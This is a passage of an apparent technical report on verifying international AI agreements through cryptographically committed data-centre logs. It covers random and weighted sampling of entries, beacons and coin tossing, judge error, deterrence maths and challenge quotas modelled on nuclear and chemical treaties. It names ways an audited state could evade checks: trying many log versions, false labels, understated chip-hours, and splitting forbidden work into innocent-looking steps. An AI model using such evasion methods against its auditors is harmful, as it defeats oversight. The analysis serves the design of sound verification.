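Making A derive its salts from a fixed key would not prevent this. As Karamuk and colleagues point out, a prover can also get a new version by reordering the items or adding a dummy item.

Opening more entries does little to slow A's search unless B opens a great many. If B opened 10,000 entries, A would need to try about 23,000 versions, which would still take only seconds. To make the search as hard as finding a collision in SHA-256, which takes about 2^128 attempts, B would have to open roughly 85,000 entries a month. If A had only 100 violating entries to hide, B would have to open more than half the log to make it that hard.

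Lim and Yong measured this attack on their own system, which commits to the intermediate results of a language model's calculation and then proves a random selection of the steps. When the selection depended only on the prover's commitment, each attempt with the small model GPT-2 took 12.5 milliseconds, so twenty attempts would take a quarter of a second. In their remedy, the verifier records exactly one commitment and only then supplies a new random number or uses a beacon value from a round fixed in advance.

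*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same requirement an explicit assumption. It describes a system for checking whether a contractor trained a model as promised. The contractor saves the model's state at regular intervals and publishes two Merkle roots on a blockchain, one for the saved states and one for the finished model. A committee then reruns a few randomly chosen intervals. The paper assumes that the commitments are binding and that the contractor cannot predict which intervals the committee will check. The seed for the random choice is a hash of the two roots and a number that becomes available only after the contractor has published the roots.

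That number may come from a beacon or from the hash of a later block on the blockchain. A beacon such as drand would be safer for two states because its members cannot choose between values. Whoever produces a block has some control over its contents and might discard a block whose hash was inconvenient.

Even with a beacon, A could cheat if it were allowed to commit to several versions of its log before the beacon value appeared and later acknowledge only the most favorable one. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect when auditors open 100 items from a set of 1,000 that contains ten bad ones. A cheat escapes detection 35% of the time with one version and 88% of the time with five.

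The NoCherry protocol allows one commitment for each agreed name, and several independent servers record when it arrives. The commitment includes the current drand round number, and the value from two rounds later determines which items are selected. Drand publishes a new value every three seconds, so the data owner has only a few seconds to register. A server that receives the commitment too late must reject it rather than use a later round, because otherwise servers that received it at slightly different times could select different samples. In 630 trials of this rule, the servers that accepted a commitment never disagreed about the round.

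The owner sees the draw as soon as everyone else does, so if it dislikes the result, it could blame a broken server and start again under a new name. To prevent this, NoCherry has the auditors check the servers' records. If the owner registered a commitment that could have passed, it must complete that audit or fail it. As a result, a real server failure can also make an honest owner fail.

B can apply a simpler version of these rules to A. B accepts one signed root for each hour, and the agreement sets the draw for, say, ten minutes after the deadline. Once B holds the root, A can avoid an unfavourable draw only by refusing to open the entries, which counts as a failure.

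### Tossing a coin together

Some states may not trust any outside beacon. B could instead supply the random number itself after receiving the root, as Lim and Yong allow, and A could not predict it. But B could try many numbers in private, send the one that selected the entries it wanted, and present the result to A as a random draw. Getting one particular entry into a list of 1,000 would take about 1,000 attempts. Getting three particular entries would take about a billion attempts, or a trillion hashes, which the RTX 5090 could compute in 36 seconds.

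In a joint coin toss, like the one that could supply salts for the network device, both sides commit to a secret number before either reveals its own. They then check the revealed numbers against the commitments and combine the two numbers.

Suppose A and B need one entry number, and A has committed to 731,204 and B to 418,377. The sum is 1,149,581, and subtracting 1,000,000 gives entry 149,581. If either side chose its number at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the other chose. In practice, each side would choose a 256-bit number, and they would use the combined result as the seed.

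In their network device, Cankaya and colleagues instead combine the numbers with XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. With XOR, B could force a result of zero by copying A's commitment, waiting for A to reveal its number, and then revealing the same number. Including each side's name in its commitment prevents this.

Their device could not use a public beacon, because an outsider who knew its random numbers could hijack network connections. The random numbers used to pick entries from A's log need no such secrecy, so a beacon is the easier option if both sides can agree on one.

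As with the salts, the side that reveals last can quit if it dislikes the result. If A revealed last and had a 5% chance of escaping each draw, it would have to quit 19 times on average before getting a draw it liked, and B would notice. But if B excused even one quit, A's chance of escaping would rise from 5% to almost 10%.

A should therefore reveal first. B could then quit instead, but it would gain less, since it would need about 1,000 draws to get one particular entry onto a list of 1,000. The agreement can discourage both sides from quitting by letting B choose all the entries if A fails to reveal its number, and by taking away B's random challenges for that month if B fails to reveal its own.

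A variation on the toss could solve the earlier problem that A cannot check a list in which B has hidden targeted challenges. B would commit to a secret number before the beacon value appeared, then use a hash of both as the seed for its 950 random picks. A could not calculate the picks without B's secret, and B could not steer them because it would have committed to the secret before knowing the beacon value. B would then add its 50 targeted entries, shuffle the list, and give A a zero-knowledge proof that at least 950 of the entries came from the seed. A would know that B had targeted no more than 50 entries, but not which ones.

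### What an index would reveal

To target its challenges, B needs some idea of where to look. A tip may supply a date, which B can match to an hourly root. Without labels, B knows nothing else about the entries.

The public manifest in Cankaya's design would be a simple index, with labels such as "prompt completion" and "file download". B would not have to trust the labels, because the auditing environment would check them whenever B challenged the data. Cankaya leaves open how much B needs to know about what it is challenging.

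For A's log, the index might contain some of these labels:

| Label | What B could target | What B would learn without opening anything |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or job record | Actions by coding agents | How much work A gives to agents |
| Range of chip counts | Large training runs | How many large runs A carries out |
| Broad project category | AI research | How much defence work A does, and when |

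Even a coarse index would also let B target sensitive entries. If all 2,000 sensitive entries carried the label "defence", B could open half of them with its 1,000 challenges.

A could limit the damage by using fewer, broader labels, or by publishing them several months late. It could also commit to the index and show it only to the computers in the auditing environment. B would then send them a rule, such as "50 jobs with more than 256 chips", and they would use a beacon value to choose among the matching entries. A would see the rule, because it monitors the link that carries challenges, but a broad rule would reveal less about B's suspicions than a list of entry numbers.

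A false index could also mislead B. If A labelled all 1,000 violating entries "customer support", B could search the research category for years without finding one. A would have to write the false labels before publishing the root, and B could expose the lie by opening any of those entries. B should therefore keep drawing some entries at random from the whole log.

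## How many entries must be opened to catch a violation

The number of random openings State B needs depends mainly on the share of entries that are violating, and very little on the log's length. In State A's log, 1,000 of the 1,000,000 entries are violating, and about 3,000 openings give B a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten entries were violating, B would need about 259,000 openings for the same chance.

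### The chance of at least one hit

B's chance of catching a violation is 1 minus the chance that it misses every violating entry. Suppose a log has ten entries, two of them violating, and B opens three different entries at random. The first is harmless with probability 8/10. If it is, seven of the remaining nine are harmless, so the second is harmless with probability 7/9. If both are harmless, the third is harmless with probability 6/8. Multiplying these gives a 47% chance of missing both violations, so B catches A 53% of the time.

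For a log of N entries, D of them violating, and n openings, the formula is:

```
P = 1 − (N−D)/N × (N−D−1)/(N−1) × … × (N−D−n+1)/(N−n+1)
```

If B opens only a small part of a long log, the proportions hardly change from one opening to the next, and every factor is close to 1 − D/N. This gives a simpler formula:

```
P ≈ 1 − (1 − D/N)^n
```

The simpler formula slightly understates B's chance of catching a violation because it allows for B drawing the same entry twice. For 3,000 openings from A's log, it gives 95.03%, while the exact figure is 95.05%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also uses an approximation to decide how many items of nuclear material to check. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, this approximation never exceeds the required number by more than three items in the cases that matter for safeguards.

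If the log contains ten violating entries, opening 3,000 entries catches at least one only about 3% of the time. For a 95% chance, B has to open 259,000 entries, or 25.9% of the log. Each violating entry then has a 74.1% chance of staying unopened, so the chance that B misses all ten is about 0.741^10, or 5%. The simpler formula gives 300,000 because it becomes inaccurate when B opens this much of the log. If there is only one violating entry, B would have to open 950,000 entries for a 95% chance of finding it.

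Computer scientists have long used this calculation to check cloud storage. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) proposed that a client test whether a server still has its file by asking for proof of a few random blocks. A longer version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, calculates that if the server has corrupted 1% of a 10,000-block file, checking 460 blocks will detect this more than 99% of the time. The same 460 checks would be enough for a file of a billion blocks if 1% were corrupted.

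Ateniese and colleagues had the same difficulty with rare faults, since spot checks will probably miss a single corrupted block. They solved it by adding an error-correcting code that lets the client rebuild a few lost blocks, so a server must damage many blocks to do lasting harm. B has no similar remedy because it cannot repair a violation it failed to notice.

### What a clean sample tells the verifier

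If B opens n entries and finds no violations, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3/n of all entries are violating. The rule comes from setting the chance of a clean sample, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5%, where p is the share of violating entries. The solution is close to p = 3/n when n is above about 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

After 3,000 clean openings, B can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in A's log are violations, meaning that if the share were 0.1% or more, a sample of this size would be clean at most about 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that A has complied, which also depends on what else B knows about A. NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, similarly warns inspectors of plant shipments that sampling can never prove a pest is absent.

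An appendix to Cankaya's draft gives the figures in the table below, except those in the last column, which use the same formula for a log like A's with ten violating entries.

| Entries opened | Violating share ruled out if all are clean (95% confidence) | Chance of a hit if 1% are violating | If 0.1% are violating | If 0.001% are violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.52% | 0.1% |
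| 300 | 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.93% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.23% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | About 100% | 95.03% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | About 100% | 99.995% | 10% |

The number of entries that must be opened barely depends on the log's length, so checking can take relatively little compute even for a huge operation. Cankaya imagines 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. With 100 more chips set aside to produce zero-knowledge proofs using zkLLM, the operator could prove about 11,000 requests a day. A day without a failed proof would then rule out a violating share above 0.028%. That share of 17 billion is still 4.8 million requests, so B also has to decide whether that many violations would matter.

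### Weighting entries by chip-hours

Ten violating entries are much easier to find if they record large computing jobs. Suppose A's data centre runs 100,000 chips all month, for a total of 72,000,000 chip-hours. If ten forbidden jobs each used 1,000 chips for 72 hours, they would account for 720,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the total.

B can take advantage of this by drawing chip-hours instead of entries. Imagine the entries laid end to end, each as long as its number of chip-hours. If the first entry used 18,432 chip-hours, it covers the numbers from 1 to 18,432, and the second entry starts at 18,433. B takes a random number between 1 and 72,000,000, for example from the agreed beacon, and opens the entry that covers it. Each draw has a 1% chance of landing on a forbidden job, so for 300 draws:

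```
P = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 = 95.1%
```

Without weighting, 300 openings would find one of the ten jobs only 0.3% of the time.

Weighting also prevents A from diluting its log. If A added 9,000,000 entries for trivial actions, its 1,000 violating entries would make up 0.01% of the log, and 3,000 unweighted openings would have a 26% chance of catching at least one. The trivial actions use almost no chip time, so adding them would have little effect on a weighted draw.

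Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem because the items they check contain different amounts of material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* considers an operator who empties as few items as possible to collect enough material for a weapon. The operator would choose the largest items, leaving fewer faults for inspectors to find. Inspectors would also be most likely to check those items if they weighted the draw by size.

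Weighting does not help B find violations that use little chip time, such as an agent rewriting eleven lines of a training schedule. If A's 1,000 violating entries together used 0.001% of the chip-hours, 3,000 weighted draws would have only a 3% chance of finding one. B therefore needs both methods. With 3,000 ordinary openings and 300 weighted ones, it would have about a 95% chance of catching either the 1,000 small actions or the ten large jobs.

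Other kinds of weighting can make an audit longer. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tests a system for checking whether a contractor fine-tuned a language model as agreed. The auditor draws more of its sample from training steps with unusual statistics, such as a sudden change in the model's error. In 200-step training runs, the group of unusual steps contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped steps. With sample sizes chosen to give at least a 90% chance of including a bad step, the method shortened audits by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. When none of the skipped steps looked unusual, the audit took 38% longer than one with an ordinary random sample.

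### Checking the weights

Each weight is the chip count multiplied by the duration in A's own entry, so A has to commit to the weights before the draw. A can do this by storing a subtotal of chip-hours at each node of the Merkle tree and including it in the node's hash. The root then fixes the total. To find the entry that covers chip-hour 40,000,000, B starts at the root and uses the subtotals to go left or right at each level, checking that each pair of subtotals adds up to the one above. The search reveals the neighbouring entry's chip-hours, but not its other contents.

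A could still commit to false weights. If it logged a job that used 1,000 chips for 72 hours as one chip for one hour, the weight would fall from 72,000 to 1, and B would almost never draw that entry. To catch this, B needs an independent measurement of the data centre's total chip-hours. If A understated all ten forbidden jobs this way, the log would be about 720,000 chip-hours short of the measured total.

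A could account for the missing chip-hours by overstating harmless jobs. But if it added them all to ten jobs, those ten entries would carry at least 1% of the weight, and 300 weighted draws would include one of them with 95% probability. Rerunning that job would show that it needed far less computing than A had logged. A would be safer overstating every harmless job by 1%, because B might not notice an extra 22 minutes logged for a 36-hour job. B therefore has to measure computing accurately enough to detect errors smaller than the share of computing it is looking for.

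### When the judge misses violations

The formulas so far assume that whoever or whatever judges an opened entry always recognises a violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of medical treatments, recommends the rule of three for trials that found no harm, but also tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the judge misses a share m of the violating entries it examines, the formula becomes:

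```
P ≈ 1 − (1 − (1 − m) × D/N)^n
```

For A's log with 1,000 violating entries, this gives:

| Violations the judge misses | Chance of detection with 3,000 openings | Openings needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 3,000 |
| 20% | 91% | 3,700 |
| 50% | 78% | 6,000 |
| 90% | 26% | 30,000 |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) accounts for inspections that miss a violation in its plan for inspecting AI chips. Each chip would save a snapshot of its memory at random times, on average once every ten days. About 5% of the chips used for a forbidden training run would save no snapshot in a given 30-day period, so inspecting them would reveal nothing. The plan aims for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days. In a stockpile of 100,000 chips, this would take about 24,300 inspections a year for a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and 60 for a run about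 400 times larger.

More openings make up for missed violations only if the misses are random. If A knows of a kind of violation that the judge always misses, A can commit only that kind and B will never find them. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) demonstrated such a weakness in checking AI outputs that vary from run to run. The checker repeated a step several times and accepted the logged answer if it was close enough in meaning to the new ones. It accepted 44 of 45 honest answers and rejected 104 of 105 that belonged to other questions. But it also accepted 27 of 29 answers fabricated for the right question, even after five reruns each.

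More reruns would not have helped, because the fabricated answers were close enough to pass. Without rejecting any honest answers, calculating a separate threshold for each answer caught 19 of the 29, while the best fixed threshold caught 9. Similarly, B gains more from fixing a blind spot than from opening more entries.

A could also create a blind spot by splitting forbidden work into steps that look innocent on their own. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent "protracted diversion", in which a state removes many small amounts of material that add up to enough for a weapon. Suppose A splits its project into 10,000 entries and the judge recognises only 1% of them as violations. B would then have only a 26% chance of catching A with 3,000 openings, even though ten times as many entries record forbidden work.

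B could respond by judging related entries together, which should make the purpose of the work easier to see. If the 10,000 entries came from 100 agent sessions of 100 entries each, B could draw an entry at random and then open its whole session. With 300 draws, B would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one forbidden session. But if all sessions were that long, B would have to open about 30,000 entries.

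### False alarms

The more entries B opens, the more often the judge will mistake lawful work for a violation. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of lawful entries, 3,000 openings will produce about 30 false alarms a month. The same openings will include only about three violating entries, so more than 90% of the alarms will be false. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest A would face at least one false alarm in 95% of months. Reducing that to 5% of months would require the judge to wrongly flag no more than about one lawful entry in 58,000.

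Existing tests are far from this level. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a check on whether the electric current feeding an AI chip matches the work its operator has declared. In test runs of a model generating text, the check had a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, which would mean 18 false alarms in 3,000 checks. Over five days of recordings, it wrongly flagged 5 of 850 time windows, each the first in a run. If B learned to ignore the first window, A could use it for forbidden work.

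When violations are rare, reducing false alarms does more to make an alarm credible than reducing misses. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) gives the medical example of a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If a test for it never gives a false positive, every positive result is correct. If the test wrongly flags one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. If it also misses 10% of real cases, the figure falls only to 4.5%.

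B can reduce false alarms by requiring two judges to flag the same entry. If each wrongly flags 1% of lawful entries and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.01%. But if each misses 20% of violations, requiring both flags will miss 36%, so B will need about 4,700 openings to keep its 95% chance of detection. B will then get about one false alarm every two months. Two language models trained on similar text would probably share some errors, making the second judge less useful.

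### How much detection deters cheating

B may not need a 95% chance of detection if A is afraid enough of being caught. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell define a covert adversary as one that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Cryptographers had usually assumed that participants would either follow the rules while trying to learn secrets or cheat regardless of the consequences. Aumann and Lindell thought the covert adversary described many businesses and governments better than either assumption.

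The deterrence factor is the minimum probability of catching an attempt to cheat. In a basic two-party protocol, one party prepares two encrypted versions of a calculation, and the second party opens one at random to check it, then uses the unopened one. A cheat who tampers with one version is caught half the time, so the deterrence factor is 1/2. With ten versions, nine of which are opened, it rises to 9/10.

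Whether a given probability is enough depends on what A could gain and lose. Let G be A's gain if it cheats undetected, L its loss if caught, and P the probability of detection. If A gains nothing when caught, cheating does not pay on average when:

```
(1 − P) × G < P × L
```

Suppose A values the forbidden research at $10 billion and expects sanctions and lost trade to cost it $40 billion if caught. The inequality becomes (1 − P) × 10 < P × 40, so B needs a detection probability above 20%. With a perfect judge, B would need about 220 openings a month if there were 1,000 violating entries, and about 22,000 if there were ten. If B opened only 3,000 a month and there were ten violating entries, it would have a 3% chance of detection, which would deter A only if the penalty were about 33 times the gain.

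Xia and colleagues apply the same inequality to a contractor who falsifies some of 200 training steps when the auditor checks ten at random. The auditor has a 5% chance of catching a single false step, so the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain. With ten false steps, the chance of catching at least one is 41%, and a penalty 1.45 times the gain is enough.

A would probably keep some of its gain even if caught, because its engineers could not unlearn what they had discovered. If A kept all of it, deterrence would require P × L > G. In the $10 billion example, B would then need a detection probability above 25%, or about 290 openings. If A believed that the research would bring lasting military superiority, it might value the gain more than any penalty B could impose, in which case even certain detection would not deter it.

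If A cheats repeatedly, B's chance of catching at least one violation grows over time. With ten violating entries and 3,000 openings each month, B has a 3% chance of detection in any one month, 30% over a year and 51% over two years. This helps B only if detection comes early enough to matter.

The penalty also depends on whether other states believe B's accusation. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends Aumann and Lindell's model by giving whoever detects cheating a certificate that convinces third parties and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. It argues that fear of public exposure would make even a small deterrence factor sufficient. In a direct opening, A's signed root, the entry, its salt and its inclusion proof would serve a similar purpose, since any government could use them to check that A had committed to that text. After a sealed opening, other governments would have only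 the verdict, so the third party's computers would need to confirm it.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which applies spot checks to commercial AI services, argues that a single detection is a powerful deterrent because it permanently destroys trust. But if false alarms do the same, honest participants have reason to stay out. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, calculate when this happens in a proposed market where strangers sell AI computing and workers who fail an audit forfeit their unpaid earnings. Suppose honest workers will accept losing 1% of their income to false alarms, audits catch 90% of the cheating they examine, and cheating on a job gains a worker as much as the job pays. Auditing can then deter cheats without driving away honest workers only if the false-alarm rate is at most 0.9%. If it is 1%, no audit frequency works, because more frequent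 audits raise the risks for honest workers and cheats in the same proportion.

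## How challenge quotas are set

The challenge quota is the number of log entries that State B may have opened in a given period. B wants a high quota because each opening raises its chance of catching a violation. State A wants a low one even if it obeys the agreement, because a random draw is as likely to pick any given sensitive entry as any given violating one. If B's officials read the entries themselves, 3,000 openings a month give them a 95% chance of reading at least one of the 1,000 violating entries. The same openings expose an average of six of the 2,000 sensitive entries, and B has a 99.8% chance of reading at least one.

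### The cost of detection in secrets

| Direct openings a month | Chance of reaching a violating entry | Average number of sensitive entries read | Chance of reading at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2 | 87% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 4,600 | 99% | 9.2 | 99.99% |

The number of exposed secrets rises steadily with the quota, while the chance of detection levels off. The first 1,000 openings expose two of A's secrets and give B a 63% chance of detection. Raising the quota from 3,000 to 4,600 exposes another three secrets and adds only four percentage points. An honest A exposes as many secrets as a cheating one. At 3,000 openings a month, it exposes 72 secrets a year, and B gains only reassurance.

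The log's length hardly matters here either. If S entries are sensitive and D are violating, a detection probability of P costs roughly:

```
exposed secrets ≈ S/D × ln(1/(1 − P))
```

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For A's log, this gives 2 × 3 = 6. Finding rare violations takes far more openings. If only ten entries were violations, B would need 259,000 openings for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and these would expose about 518 secrets, a quarter of the total.

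Negotiators could in principle calculate the best quota. Let V be the value of catching A in a month with 1,000 violations, reduced to allow for the chance that A is honest, and let c be the cost of one exposed secret. Another opening is worthwhile as long as the detection it adds is worth more than the secrets it exposes. For a log of N entries, the best number of openings is then:

```
n = N/D × ln((D × V)/(S × c))
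```

The best quota is about 3,000 openings if a detection is worth 40 secrets, and about 5,300 if it is worth 400. If it is worth two or fewer, B should open nothing. Nobody can measure V or c precisely, but the best quota grows with the logarithm of V/c, so two governments that disagreed tenfold about the value of a secret would be only about 2,300 openings apart.

B could also accept a lower quota if it only needs to deter A. In the earlier example of a $10 billion gain and a $40 billion penalty, 220 openings a month were enough and would expose about five secrets a year.

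### Opening more entries while revealing less

Sealed openings ease the conflict most. In the auditing environment, B's officials see only a verdict, so they read none of the six secrets.

Computing power then becomes the limit. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, A's 1,000,000 entries use an average of 72 chip-hours each. Each cluster in the auditing environment would need about 300 chips running all month to rerun 3,000 randomly chosen entries in full. Rerunning 259,000 entries would take 25,900 chips per cluster, more than a quarter of the number in the data centre.

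A can also open only some fields of an entry. This might be enough if the agreement just capped the size of training runs, but B cannot rely on A's labels to check a ban on certain research. Suppose B reads the project category of 3,000 entries but sees only 1,000 of them in full. The average number of secrets exposed in full falls from six to two, but the chance of catching a mislabelled violation also falls to 63%, the same as with a quota of 1,000.

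Some secrets also lose their value with time. Suppose half of A's remaining sensitive entries stop being sensitive each year. If B waited two years before reading its 3,000 entries, it would learn on average 1.5 secrets that were still sensitive, instead of six. But it would also learn about any forbidden research two years late, when A might already have used the results.

For each month's log, the agreement could allow 300 openings promptly and 2,700 more after two years. This would expose about two live secrets and give B a 26% chance of catching A promptly and a 95% chance of catching it eventually. A would have to keep its records for more than two years. Secrets that stay sensitive indefinitely, such as a weakness in a submarine, would still need sealed openings.

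Targeted challenges need their own quota because B's choice of entries determines how many secrets it reads. If B aimed 50 challenges at the nights of a naval exercise, it might read 50 secrets in a month, eight times as many as with 3,000 random openings. A could insist on sealed openings for all targeted challenges. But if random challenges were opened directly, A could tell which entries B had targeted, and this could expose an informant. To hide its targeted challenges among the random ones, B would have to accept sealed openings for both.

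The Chemical Weapons Convention also separates routine checks from checks based on suspicion. Inspectors regularly visit declared facilities, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that any member state may request a "challenge" inspection of any facility it suspects, declared or not.

### Quotas in nuclear treaties

How much a quota can verify depends on what each check covers. New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, compared with 28 under its predecessor, START I. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* divides the 18 into ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections. Type One inspections took place at bases with deployed missiles and bombers, and each could gather information that had required two inspections under START I.

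The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American non-profit, therefore considered the 18 inspections equivalent to 28 under the old treaty. The inspections also had to cover only 35 sites instead of 70, so each site could be inspected about twice as much as before.

A log quota should specify whether it counts single entries or agent sessions. If each session contained 100 entries, a monthly quota of 3,000 sessions would let B open 300,000 entries instead of 3,000, and read 600 secrets.

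In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call New START's small number of highly structured inspections a suggestive precedent for data centres. The precedent fits counting chips better than reading logs, because 18 inspections a year would let a state visit just over half of 35 sites, whereas B would need about 514,000 openings a month to cover the same share of A's log.

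The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, set a declining quota for inspections. It allowed each side 20 inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all (Reagan Library, 1987). These inspections ended in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The decline made sense because both sides had to destroy all the missiles within three years, which left less to inspect. A's data centre will still be there after three years, probably with more chips, so only growing trust could justify a falling quota.

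Other parts of the INF Treaty fit a log better:

- Neither side could use more than half of its yearly quota in any one country that hosted the other's missiles. An agreement on AI could similarly limit B to 25 of its 50 targeted challenges on any one project or day, which would make fishing harder.
- Each side could make six extra requests a year for the other to open the roofs of mobile missile shelters within six hours and display the missiles to satellites. B could likewise have a separate, larger quota for openings that reveal only chip counts.
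- Inspectors continuously monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country, in addition to the quota. Devices that hash all of a data centre's traffic would have a similar role.

The treaty also began with inspections of nearly every declared site, and these did not count toward the yearly quota. B cannot open A's whole log, but the first months could include extra sealed openings to measure how often the equipment fails and how often the judge raises false alarms.

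### Changing the quota over time

Inspectors do not always use their full quota. In October of New START's second year, the United States had conducted 14 of its 18 inspections and Russia 12, according to the official tally *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. If one side had used all 18, the other would have known that no more inspectors could come until the next treaty year. An exhausted quota would not protect A in the same way, because B could challenge October's entries in January.

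B therefore has less need to save challenges than inspectors have to save inspections, and letting B save them would be risky for A. If B saved 50 targeted challenges a month from January to November, it could make 600 in December and concentrate them on one military exercise. The INF Treaty set its inspection quota by calendar year, and that article did not provide for carrying inspections over. A reasonable compromise for A's log would be to let unused random challenges carry over for one month, in case B's equipment breaks down, and to let unused targeted challenges expire.

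The quota could also rise after an anomaly, so that an honest A would face few openings in a normal month. Suppose B usually opens 1,000 entries a month and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful ones, giving an honest A about one false alarm a month. If a single alarm raised the quota to 10,000, an honest A would face the higher quota in 63% of months. If three alarms were needed, an honest A would face it in 8% of months, and an A with 1,000 violating entries would face it in 32%.

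The extra openings help B interpret its alarms. Among 1,000 openings, B would expect one alarm from an honest log and two from the violating one, which are hard to tell apart. Among 10,000, it would expect about 10 and 20, which are easier to distinguish. The higher quota should lapse after an agreed period without excess alarms. Otherwise, one month of excess alarms would subject A to the extra openings indefinitely.

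The agreement also has to define what the quota scales with. If the quota were 0.3% of all entries, A could reduce it by recording ten actions in each entry. A's log would then contain 100,000 entries, and B could open only 300. If A packed its 1,000 violations into 100 of these entries, B's chance of finding at least one would fall from 95% to 26%. A fixed quota of 3,000 entries would keep the chance at 95%.

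However, a fixed quota becomes too small if A's data centre grows. In the earlier example, B needed 300 draws weighted by chip-hours for a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten forbidden jobs that together used 1% of the total. If A expanded from 100,000 chips to 1,000,000, the same jobs would use 0.1% of the total, and 300 draws would have a 26% chance of catching one. Setting the quota at one weighted draw per 240,000 chip-hours would raise it to 3,000 draws and restore the 95% chance.

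Chip-hours are also harder to manipulate than entry counts, because B can try to measure them independently. The agreement would need to count an hour on a faster chip as more than one chip-hour, since a forbidden job takes fewer hours on it.

### Why a small right to refuse defeats a large quota

A might accept a higher quota if it could refuse a few challenges. But a right to refuse even 1% would cut B's chance of seeing a violation from 95% to practically zero. With 3,000 challenges, A could refuse 30, and the draw would include only three violating entries on average. A could refuse to open those three and the six sensitive entries, and still have 21 refusals left.

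Even a few refusals do a lot of damage if A saves them for violating entries:

| Refusals allowed in 3,000 challenges | Chance that B still sees a violating entry |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 6 | 3% |
| 30 | Practically zero |

Making more challenges does not help if the refusal allowance stays at 1%. With 30,000 challenges, the draw would include 30 violating entries on average, but A would have 300 refusals, enough to refuse them all. The allowance has to be well below the share of violating entries that B wants to detect. At 0.05%, A would have only 15 refusals, and B would have a 99.8% chance of seeing a violation. But 15 refusals would not cover the 60 sensitive entries in the draw, so A would get little of the protection it wanted.

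A right to refuse can be worse when its condition is vague. New START let either side temporarily exempt facilities from inspection in exceptional cases. The United States and Russia had already suspended inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. On 8 August 2022, during talks on resuming them, Russia invoked the exemption for its facilities subject to inspection, citing the clause in its Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022).

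*Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) reports that Russia blamed the pause on the United States, which it accused of trying to hold inspections on conditions that ignored "existing realities". US intelligence analysts thought the real reason was probably frustration over American support for Ukraine, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Takes Back Seat to the War in Ukraine* (National Intelligence Council, 2022). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses the treaty's expiry, which left the two countries with no bilateral limit on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time in decades.

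Suspending challenges to a log would do less damage than suspending missile inspections. Party A would have to keep publishing roots during the suspension and would owe party B the overdue openings afterwards, whereas inspectors cannot go back and count the missiles that stood at a base in 2021.

### Sealed opening instead of refusal

The Chemical Weapons Convention governs inspections of sensitive places through "managed access", whose rules appear in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The inspected state may cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking for banned substances or their traces. It may also limit inspectors to a set number of buildings of their choice. But it may not use these protections to conceal a violation, and if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort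 to resolve the suspicion by other means.

For A's log, the other means could be a compulsory sealed opening. A could choose to have up to 1% of the challenged entries opened in the auditing environment instead of directly, but could not refuse to open any.

| Rule for 3,000 challenges | Chance that someone or something judges a violating entry | Average number of secrets B reads |
|---|---|---|
| Direct opening, no refusals | 95% | 6 |
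| Direct opening, 30 refusals | Practically zero | 0 |
| Direct opening, 30 moves to the auditing environment | 95% | 0 |

This arrangement also needs much less computing than sealing all 3,000 openings. Rerunning 30 average jobs takes 2,160 chip-hours, which three chips could do in a month. But B would depend heavily on the sealed judge, because A would send its violations there.

When A moves an entry, B also learns that something in it may be sensitive. To make the moves less revealing, an honest A could use all 30 every month, moving the six sensitive entries and 24 harmless ones.

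Several rules in the convention would transfer easily to AI logs. Inspectors have to start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable, may not keep irrelevant material, and must report how well the state cooperated. The inspected state may have up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before it must let them into the site, so inspectors need to watch the exits for vehicles carrying away evidence. Such time limits matter less for a log, because A cannot remove an entry during a delay without failing the challenge. The state's right to log off computers would defeat an AI inspection, since the computers hold the evidence.

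### Fault allowances

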